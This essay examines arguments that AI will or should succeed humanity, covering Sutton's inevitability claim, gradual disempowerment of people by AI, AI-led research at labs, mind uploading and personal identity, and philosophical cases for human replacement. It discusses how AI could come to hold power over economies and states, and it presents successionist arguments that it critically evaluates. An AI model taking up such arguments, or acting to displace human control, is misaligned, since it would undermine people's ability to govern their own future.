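His claim that researchers will figure out how intelligence works may be false, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because companies already build capable AI that they don't understand. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that modern AI is "grown more than designed", as The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports.

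There is also no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level, and in mathematics it hasn't. But the claim that researchers "won't stop" is a prediction about what people will choose, and some of them would like to go slower. In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (getting AI to do what its developers intend, and noticing when it doesn't) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

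The claim that the most intelligent beings gain power is the weakest part of the argument for inevitability. Mathematicians don't run governments, and the most intelligent person in a company usually works for somebody else. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that an intelligent system need not have goals of its own, so an "intelligent servant" is conceivable. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. His best evidence would be that humans decide the fate of lions and elephants, though they aren't stronger than those animals. But humans wanted land and food that other animals were using. Whether AIs will have comparable goals depends partly on how people train them.

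### Where Sutton turns from forecast to welcome

Up to this point in the interview, Sutton is forecasting. He allows that some possible outcomes are bad, and says he is just trying to be realistic and to ask how people should feel. When Patel then asks for his thoughts on the variety of possible futures, Sutton starts recommending an attitude: "I do encourage people to think positively about it."

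The four steps don't support that recommendation, but Sutton gives separate reasons for it. He says that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so success would be a triumph for science. He also describes a universe that went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. In his view, living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design and so be able to change them. This last reason requires researchers to understand what they build, and according to Pachocki they don't. This exchange can't settle whether succession would be good.

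Sutton later says that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This fits badly with his forecast, because if succession will come whatever people want, it will be imposed on everyone who would have refused it.

### Losing control without a takeover

AIs could also gain power without wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might gradually hand power to AIs, each time for a sensible reason. It argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces human labour and judgement.

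Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend those wages, which gives companies a reason to make what people want to buy. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them with AI. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make things for people.

Dean Ball, who heads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) how the same thing could happen to governments. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes, so they had to bargain with large numbers of people. Machines could do the policing, and data centres could supply the revenue. Elections might continue while voters lost the power that made rulers listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources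 and so depend less on taxpayers.

Culture is the least obvious case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the argument that, to last, ideas have so far had to keep people alive and productive. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade sex and relied on converts, have almost died out. If machines create and spread most ideas, an idea could flourish even while ruining the people who believe it.

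Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses would reinforce each other. People now use the state to restrain companies, but companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the state. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, in which people have solved alignment but must still stay in control while AI outcompetes them at nearly everything.

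*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind and notes that they share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But those people might well interrupt it, since they would still have votes and, for a while, could strike. Much depends on whether they act before governments and companies can do without them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to think humanity still has control to lose. Someone who doubts this could cite Sutton's remark that most people have no influence over who commands nuclear weapons, or Ball's comment to 80,000 Hours that people arguably lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. But the paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that it exists at different levels. A woman who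 can't influence nuclear policy may still be able to find work, feed her children and move to another town, and she could lose those abilities too.

### Would humans end up like the aristocracy?

People can lose power without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans have a shrinking share of influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. If AI makes the economy ten times as large and the human share falls to 10%, people receive 100 units and are two-thirds richer. If it falls to 1%, they receive 10 units and are much poorer.

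David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, he points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings became figureheads.

Duvenaud means this as a warning, but it also suggests a reply. An English duke today has far less power than his ancestor had in 1750, but he has antibiotics and central heating, and his children are much less likely to die before him. If humans lose power the way dukes did, they may have little to complain about.

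That outcome depended on conditions that an AI economy may not reproduce. Industry made things for human bodies and tastes, so a duke could use the same medicines as a factory owner. Many aristocrats also owned something industry needed, such as coal under their fields or land where cities were growing. People who own land or shares could similarly live off an AI economy, but most people own little of either. Owners also keep their income only as long as courts and police enforce their claims to it, and English industrialists upheld property law because they relied on it themselves.

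England is also a favourable example to pick. Russian aristocrats lost their estates after 1917, and many lost their lives.

Horses are a gloomier comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had taken over their work. But humans, unlike horses, can already vote and own property. The history of oil states suggests that the starting position matters. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s, and the ruling family became very rich while most people stayed poor. Two countries can't prove a rule, but they fit the idea that people benefit from wealth they didn't produce when they already have firm control of the government. The aristocracy reply therefore gives humans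 some hope, if they secure their incomes and legal rights while they are still needed.

### How much AI research does AI now lead?

If AI is taking over skilled work from people, this should show first at AI companies, which have the best models and the strongest reasons to use them. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate was not independent, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

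A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises a more general problem with measures of the share of work done by AI, which is that they ignore how AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, its share rises even though people have given up none of their work.

Measuring the speed of progress avoids that problem. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not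 have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

As a rough calculation, if people did as much as before and AI-led work made up 26% of the new total, Anthropic's figure, the total would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times the old one. That is well short of the doubling in METR's central estimate. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

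According to *The AI Downside*, OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human working day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's success rate on tests of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

All this supports Sutton's prediction that research will go past the human level, and it shows the beginnings of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. It is weaker evidence that AI will take power, because people at these companies still choose the goals, pay for the computers and can cancel a project. AI could lead most of the research without gaining control over it.

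The comparison holds only while the owner can tell what the contractor is doing. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

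### Ball's "silent consensus"

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, OpenAI executive Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" in most of the AI industry that AI will surpass human intelligence and take more and more control of companies and governments. He said that people in the industry hold this view because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good. The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November, Ball published a version of it as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

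He rejects the consensus partly because AI has displaced people more slowly than one would expect from its abilities. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to a believer in the consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

That is a fair point about speed, but slow change can still be complete. Factories eventually replaced their steam engines with electric motors, though it took decades because owners had to rebuild the factories to get the benefit. Ball admits that he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies start outcompeting human ones, many of the basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

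For the rest of his case, he simply refuses to accept that succession is inevitable. "I detest the sense of inevitability," he told the audience. Unlike an eclipse, succession depends partly on what people at AI companies choose to do. A researcher who thinks it is inevitable can tell herself that someone else would do her work if she stopped. If enough researchers reason this way, they bring about what they predicted. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology leaders for promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Those leaders stand to benefit if people believe this, but it could still be true.

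Ball wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs and every high-stakes AI action to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organization. His own account of power shows that this will be difficult. If rulers listened to people because they needed them, a law requiring them to keep listening may not be enough once that need is gone. Ball acknowledges this, borrowing James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rules that exist only on paper. His team has only begun to look for stronger protections. Meanwhile, AI company leaders have started to argue in public about whether people should hand over control at all.

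### Technologies that societies held back

Societies have sometimes decided against using a technology. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies, and thirty years later no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice didn't spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. These limits didn't require a world government or agreement on how the world should be run.

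AI is harder to hold back than human cloning because it gives countries economic and military advantages that cloning does not. Governments have shown less restraint with technologies that offer such advantages. The great powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons but kept their own. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

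AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons in some ways. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can look for the plants that produce them. Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres full of specialized chips, which are also hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy. History suggests that governments could delay superintelligence for a long time if the main powers wanted to, but there is no historical example of states permanently giving up something this useful.

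### What "inevitable" can mean

Succession would not happen if people stopped building more intelligent machines and didn't enhance themselves, whereas the sun will eventually burn out whatever anyone does. When Sutton calls succession inevitable, he is predicting that people will keep building such machines or enhance themselves.

A traffic jam is a closer comparison. Each driver would prefer an empty road, and one driver staying home makes no noticeable difference, but the jam exists only because they all chose to drive. A forecaster can confidently predict the jam, and a city can still reduce it with a toll. Similarly, one company may be unable to prevent succession by withdrawing from the race, but the main governments could if they acted together.

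Sutton's argument also relies on the words "over time". Over a long enough period, a small yearly risk becomes almost certain to happen. Suppose people trying to hold back superintelligence have a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that they have never failed after *n* years is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If people got better at holding back the technology and the risk halved every century, the chance of holding it back forever would be about 13%. Cheaper computing, however, would raise the risk. So even in the very long run, succession is inevitable only if people fail to keep reducing the risk. A delay that eventually failed could still matter a great deal. If it lasted a century, nearly everyone alive today would live out their lives before succession happened,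 and people would have time to influence what kind of minds came next.

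## Would people who merged with machines still exist afterwards?

Kurzweil expects people who are alive today to become the superhuman minds of the future. If he is right, a woman who connects her brain to the cloud in 2038 will still exist in 2045, with a vastly larger mind, and intelligence won't have passed to anyone else. But if she ceases to exist in the process, the being that has her name in 2045 is her successor, and merging is a voluntary form of replacement.

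Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity. "Identity" here means being one and the same thing, not just being exactly alike. Two new coins can be exactly alike, but someone who loses one has still lost a coin.

### The copy and the gradual replacement

Kurzweil discusses two cases in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. An earlier version of the discussion, in his *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), starts with a copy. While a woman sleeps, tiny machines travel through the capillaries of her brain and record every relevant detail. Technicians load the record into a nonbiological body that looks and moves like hers. Kurzweil calls this copy "You 2". In the morning You 2 has all her memories, believes it is her and likes its new body. Her friends would be content with it. But she would refuse to let the technicians dispose of her old body, because she is still in it. Kurzweil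 concludes that You 2 is conscious but a different person, who shared her pattern of brain connections only at the moment of copying.

In the second case, surgeons replace one small part of her brain with a device. She wakes up, perhaps with a better memory, and nobody would say she had become someone else. She has more such operations until no biological part of her brain remains. At no point was there a second person, so Kurzweil concludes that she has survived.

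He himself then raises the difficulty that the woman at the end of the second case is "entirely equivalent" to You 2, with the same pattern in the same kind of hardware. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil puts the dilemma more starkly. Copying him and then destroying the original would be "the end of me", yet this too is equivalent to replacing him gradually.

He tries to resolve this by comparing gradual replacement with what bodies already do. Cells in the lining of the small intestine last about a week, and he says that the molecules in a neuron turn over within a month. The claim about neurons is too strong, since most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life, but much of the brain's matter does change. People survive this turnover, so he thinks they would also survive a change to electronics.

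Kurzweil's 2024 book is more tentative about whether the copy, You 2, is the same person as the original. According to *The Problem of Smith* (Bauer, 2025), the book suggests that You 2 probably isn't. Kurzweil also wonders in the book whether one consciousness might "somehow encompass all copies". But the person in the old body would feel nothing if someone pinched You 2, which is a reason to doubt that the two share a consciousness.

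### Is a person a pattern of information?

Kurzweil's comparison depends on the view that a person is a pattern that lasts while its matter is replaced, much as a river keeps its shape while the water changes. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this view "patternism". In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), which Nautilus published, she explains that the pattern is the way a brain computes. According to patternism, the brain's senses, memory, attention and reasoning together make up an algorithm, and anything that runs the same algorithm is the same person.

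Schneider tests the view on Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. The scan works and the android goes off to live Jake's life, but Jake is horrified to find himself still in the scanner with his tumour.

If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, the android and the man in the scanner would both be the man who entered the laboratory, and so would be identical to each other. But one of them is dying and the other isn't, so having the pattern can't be enough. Kurzweil already accepts this when he says that You 2 is someone else, so he can't also hold that a person is nothing more than a pattern.

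Bauer, a philosopher and theologian, concludes that survival also requires a soul, because a soul can't be duplicated. That doesn't follow, since the further requirement could be physical. Appealing to a soul also gives little practical help in identifying who has survived. In Bauer's own example, a technician's work results in three men who all remember being Smith, and no test could reveal which of them has Smith's soul.

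Schneider considers a possible physical requirement for survival, that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walked into the laboratory and out again, but the android's path began somewhere else. This requirement fits both of Kurzweil's verdicts, because You 2 appears in a new place while the gradually replaced brain stays in its skull.

Schneider points out that, with the requirement added, the mindscan company would be selling replacements for its customers, not immortality. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* describes Kurzweil's hope of restoring people from stored information into new bodies after a fatal accident. On the amended view, the restored person would also be a replacement, another You 2.

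### Does it matter how fast the parts change?

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person must survive both of Kurzweil's procedures or neither. They assume that the copying destroys the original and that both procedures produce identical artificial brains. They then imagine a third procedure, in which billions of artificial neurons settle beside the natural ones, learn their behaviour and all take over at the flip of a switch.

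This sudden replacement differs from the destructive copy only in distance. The new neurons are a few thousandths of a millimetre from the old ones, whereas the copy may be across the room. It would be odd if a person survived when the new brain was 93 centimetres away and died when it was 94. Sudden replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days, and there seems to be no particular speed at which the procedure becomes fatal. Wiley and Koene conclude that neither distance nor speed affects whether the person survives.

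Small differences can add up, however. Pulling out all of a man's hairs makes him bald, even though pulling out any single hair doesn't. Weber makes this logical point in passing in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, then argues that the speed of replacement does matter for ordinary things. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is still the same tree, but if something destroyed all its cells and instantly replaced them, the result would be a new tree.

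Weber explains the difference between gradual and sudden replacement by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones. In a gradual replacement, the old parts work alongside the new ones and help produce the object's later states. After a sudden replacement, little or nothing of the old object remains to do this. For the same reason, a sculptor who reassembled the dust of a lost Michelangelo sculpture would have made a replica, even if every grain were back in its place.

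This is the best defence of Kurzweil's two verdicts because it identifies something that gradual replacement preserves and copying doesn't. But that something comes in degrees, so there may be speeds of replacement at which nobody could say whether the patient had survived.

### Would the replaced brain be conscious?

A brain could keep its pattern while its parts are slowly replaced and still lose consciousness along the way. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore asks both whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be him. His preferred method of uploading is to go "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout" (quoted in Zimmer 2011, *Excerpt*).

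Chalmers had argued in 1995 that consciousness would last. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. His behaviour never changes, because the chips send his muscles the same signals. If he has no experience at the end, it either vanished all at once or faded. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then halfway through he would look at a tomato, experience a faint pink and sincerely report a vivid red. He would be thinking clearly but wrong about nearly everything he felt. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that the man's experience would stay the same throughout.

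People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But those patients have brain damage that disturbs their judgement, while the man's reasoning is intact. Better objections are that the chips might be impossible to make, or that consciousness depends on the chemistry of neurons as well as their signals. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, sees little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all. Chalmers's argument makes that doubt less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

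Even if he is right, continued consciousness doesn't settle the question of identity, since You 2 is conscious as well.

### Are people animals?

All of these views allow that a person could stop being biological. According to animalism, a person is a living organism and nothing more. A person therefore exists as an embryo, before having any thoughts, and would still exist in a permanent coma. On this view, Kurzweil's woman might survive a few implants, as people survive hip replacements, but she can't become a machine, because a machine isn't a living animal.

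In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli imagines that the environment collapses and people save themselves by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with nonbiological material. An animalist would have to call this the extinction of humanity, even if everyone kept their memories and plans. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. Brain transplants raise a similar problem for animalism. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, and the person who woke up had her memories, most people would say that she had changed bodies.

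These cases favour the view that people are minds, but Sauchelli points out that this view can include more than its supporters expect. If human minds need only certain mental states, and computers can have them, then some AIs that were never human might count as "some of us". He doubts that present AI systems qualify. Even if an AI did, being the same kind of thing as a particular woman would not make it her, so building a similar mind the day after she died would not bring her back.

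### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit thought the dispute gave identity too much importance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and nothing favours one over the other. It seems to follow that he no longer exists. Yet if only one half had survived, people would have said that he had lived. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits that normally links a person's earlier and later life. Usually this chain links a person to only one later person, so people mistake it for identity.

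On this view, the woman who wakes up beside You 2 has less to lose than she thinks. If the technicians killed her that morning, she would lose only the few hours since the scan. A patient whose sedative wipes out a morning's memories loses about as much, and nobody mourns him. Most people will still feel that she dies and he doesn't. Parfit admitted that even he found his view hard to believe.

Parfit's view is more favorable to copying than Kurzweil's, but it raises a problem for the merger Kurzweil predicts. Parfit's two cases keep the pattern the same, whereas the merger would enlarge it a millionfold, or about twenty doublings. If people begin to connect their brains in 2038 and finish in 2045, their minds will have to double in capacity about every four months. That rate seems hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own description of a person as "a pattern that changes slowly". By comparison,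 a newborn's brain grows to about four times its size by adulthood, which is only two doublings, and an adult remembers almost nothing of being a baby.

Added capacity needn't erase what was there before. A woman who learns Chinese and chess keeps her old memories, and a woman who merged with a machine could keep hers too. Her survival depends more on how much those memories would still influence what she wants and does. If her old character guides the larger mind, she has survived in the way Parfit cared about, but very little of her has survived if the larger mind only stores that character and seldom draws on it.

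### Agar's wager and the value of being human

Someone offered a merger would have to decide before philosophers had settled whether she would survive it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar treats the decision as a bet, modelled on Pascal's wager about God. Merging is a good bet only if the chance that she survives, multiplied by the value of the merged life, is greater than the value of the biological life she would otherwise have. Agar argues that by the time people can upload their minds, medicine will also have made that biological life very valuable.

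Kurzweil's forecasts strengthen Agar's case. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects that between 2029 and 2035, people who look after their health will start to gain more than a year of life expectancy each year. If so, a woman who declines to merge will have a long and healthy life ahead of her. Even if the merged life would be five times as good, she should accept only if her chance of surviving is above 20%. A million times the capacity wouldn't obviously make her life a million times better, though Kurzweil might say that it would be far more than five times as good. She also couldn't count on stopping if something went wrong, because devices that did exactly what her neurons had done would make her report that she felt fine, whether or not she felt anything.

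Agar's other argument would apply even if everyone survived. He objects to *radical* enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans, but accepts more modest kinds. He thinks that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another, a view he calls species-relativism. For example, many parents treasure the months they spend patiently teaching a child to read. Beings who could learn a language in a second would not have that experience and might see no point in it. A person who became such a being would lose something she now has good reason to value. Her later satisfaction wouldn't show that she had chosen well, because she would be judging by different standards.

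In reply, Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" suggests that something is valuable for a person if she would want to want it once she fully understood what it was like. Some of her own ideals may therefore be beyond the reach of a human brain. For example, someone who loves music might love posthuman music more if she could hear it properly. Children also stop enjoying their favourite games as they grow up, but few adults wish they had remained children.

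This reply works best when enhancement gives people more of something they already care about, such as music or mathematics. It works less well for goods that depend on human limits, such as spending months teaching a child to read, because greater ability removes those limits. People also weigh these goods differently. Agar's argument gives a devoted parent a good reason to refuse radical enhancement, but a mathematician who wants to understand things no human can might reasonably accept it.

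### Would merger leave any humans behind?

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the human species would die out whether machines displaced people or people turned themselves into posthumans. Many people in Silicon Valley reject a takeover by separate AIs and want posthumans to be "extensions of us", but Torres still counts them as supporters of extinction.

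Torres divides the programme into two steps. People first create or become a posthuman species, and that species then replaces humanity. Torres calls accepting the first step but rejecting the second the "coexistence view", and accepting both the "replacement view". Torres thinks the first view leads to the second in practice, because ordinary humans would have no economic or political use but would still consume resources that posthumans could use themselves. Posthumans might even have ethical reasons to let humanity end, for example if they judged human lives too sad. Torres therefore finds it "totally implausible" that they would keep humans around.

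This is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and it doesn't show that everyone who hopes for merger wants humans to disappear. Someone who supports a new motorway may wrongly believe that the village beside it will survive, without wanting the village gone.

As a prediction, it assumes that stronger beings wouldn't give up resources for weaker ones. They might have to give up very little. In the future Torres describes, posthumans surround the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so leaving it alone would be like a millionaire giving up a twentieth of a cent. But they still might not do it. Most people could feed the birds in their garden all winter for very little money, and most don't. The early years would also be more dangerous, because posthumans still on Earth would need the same land and electricity as everyone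 else.

Humans have a mixed record with weaker species. Governments protect about a sixth of the world's land, and people have paid to save mountain gorillas and whales that they could have driven to extinction. Yet wild mammals now make up only a few percent of the total weight of mammals, and people and livestock make up nearly all the rest. If posthumans treated humans as humans have treated wild animals, some humans would survive, but with much less of the world.

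The first merged posthumans would have a motive to spare humans that people lack toward gorillas, because they would have parents, friends and perhaps children who had refused to merge. Whether they still cared about these people would depend on how much of their old character survived. Kurzweil's claim about identity therefore bears on Torres's prediction, which is more likely to be right if merged people don't remain themselves. Even if they do, love for a few relatives might not protect strangers. European settlers were fully human and loved their families, but they still took other people's land. Every powerful group of posthumans would also have to show restraint, since a single group that didn't could take what the others had left alone.

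Torres is therefore right that coexistence wouldn't happen by default, but calling it "totally implausible" is too strong. Coexistence would depend on what the posthumans cared about and whether they could enforce limits on one another.

*Homo sapiens* could also disappear through its members' own decisions, if nearly everyone chose to merge and the rest had few children. Philosophers who study extinction don't all count this as a disaster. Sauchelli quotes Hilary Greaves, who writes that humans evolving into a distinct species "would not in and of itself be cause for concern". Such evolution would take many thousands of years, and no generation would notice it. Merger on Kurzweil's timetable would take a few decades, so many of the people who refused it would live to become part of a small minority.

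## Would it be good if better minds took humanity's place?

*Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. Most people find this repellent, but the main philosophical argument for it starts from something that many of them believe. They think that pain is bad for a dog because of how it feels, just as it is for a person, and they would probably say the same of a machine that could feel pain. The argument extends this thought from pain to everything that makes a life worth living:

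1. A life is valuable because of what it contains, such as happiness, understanding and rich experience, and not because of the species of whoever lives it.
2. Artificial minds could have more of these things than humans can.
3. The same land, energy and materials would support more of them in artificial minds than in humans.
4. The world would therefore be better if artificial minds took over the resources that humans use.

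Philosophers call this kind of argument impartial because it gives humans no extra weight for being human. Some people reject it for that reason, but it has problems even if we accept impartiality.

### Shiller's peaceful extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller published the fullest academic version in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that engineers will be able to build minds with any morally relevant feature they choose, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that wear out.

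The main step in Shiller's argument concerns future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for slightly cheaper energy today. But an energy policy also affects which couples meet and when they have children, so the people who live in the hotter world would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. People who still think the policy is wrong must care how well the future goes, whoever lives in it. Shiller argues that they should then also want to make the future much better when that takes little sacrifice, and that artificial minds are another group who might live in it.

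He concludes that once engineers can design creatures that have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, humans should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to forbid anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or something less strict.

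His principle applies only if living people would lose comparatively little, so they would have to be able to go through extinction in relative comfort. Shiller thinks they could, because the last humans would have artificial companions. But much of what people do now would lose its point if nobody came after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the example of cancer research, which may not succeed in the researchers' lifetimes. Danaher partly answers this in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that go on after present people have died. A novelist could then write for those offspring. This wouldn't console a couple who want grandchildren, though, and it gives people a reason to create artificial minds but no reason to stop having children. Balistreri (2024) points out in *Why Should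 We Build Artificial People?* that a family could have both human and artificial children.

The ban on force is a further difficulty, because a voluntary extinction would need nearly everyone to agree, generation after generation. It probably wouldn't happen even if Shiller persuaded most people. If each generation were half the size of the last, humanity would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to shrink from eight billion people to one, and families who ignored the plan would soon make up most of the people left. The Amish in North America, for example, number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in under three centuries.

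Shiller also replies to people who think something valuable would disappear with humanity. Some say a good life needs imperfections and obstacles. He answers that evolution is unlikely to have given humans the ideal amount of misery, whereas designers could give artificial minds whatever limits would do them good. Others would rather improve humans than replace them, but he expects that building new minds will be easier than repairing old ones, and points out that improved humans would still need food and space. Some value humans for adding to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial minds could be far more varied than people are, but he allows that "a token number" of humans might live on in small communities, which is a large concession because humanity would then not be extinct.

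### Replacement as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make a more cautious proposal. They think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss, and they want successors ready in case climate change or an incurable virus is about to cause it. They picture humanoid robots that study particular people and copy their memories, habits and tastes. Their inspiration is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes a robot can learn to become her dying daughter.

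These robots probably wouldn't be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça hold that they would still preserve part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy, because they could treat one another well. They might also restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution toward beings like humans.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler worries that the effort of creating AI successors would do more good if it went into preventing extinction. He accepts that some insurance is sensible, since prevention can fail, but he doubts that unconscious robots would preserve much. He expects that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if they played the piano brilliantly or finished a great novel in that time. A planet of unconscious scientists and chess champions, with nobody to notice what they achieved, also seems to him to have little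 value.

This is convincing about the robots' own existence, but less so about the hope that they might restart life. Seeds in a seed bank feel nothing, but the bank is still worth having because of what can grow from them. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots could be worth building for the same reason, if they had a realistic chance of restarting life.

### Would the successors feel anything?

Shiller's argument fails if the successors have no experiences, and nobody can yet tell whether a machine has any. In 2023 nineteen researchers, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, listed the features that each of the main scientific theories of consciousness requires. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building one.

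The theories themselves are in doubt. *Global workspace theory* holds that information becomes conscious when a brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once, and a computer could do that with the right program. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. On that theory an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. In April 2025 a team that included supporters of both theories published a test of them on 256 people, and the brain recordings contradicted important predictions of each.

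Asking AI systems whether they are conscious doesn't help much. Susan Schneider and a colleague proposed a test that includes questions about reincarnation and leaving one's body, ideas that come easily to a being with experiences. But Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass it. These models have learned from many human discussions of such ideas. Companies also train their models in how to talk about consciousness, so outsiders can learn little from whether a model claims or denies that it is conscious.

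In October 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment that depended less on what a model had read. Its researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, the most capable model named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests a model can sometimes detect its own internal state. But a car's dashboard also displays the engine's state without feeling anything, so the result doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

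Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious doesn't by itself defeat the impartial argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are conscious, and that if they are, they get a hundred times as much value as humans from the same resources. On average, replacement then produces ten times as much value as keeping humans, so someone who judges gambles only by their average result would accept it. A better reason to refuse is that extinction can't be undone, whereas people who wait for the science of consciousness to improve could still create successors later.

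### Would they want anything worthwhile?

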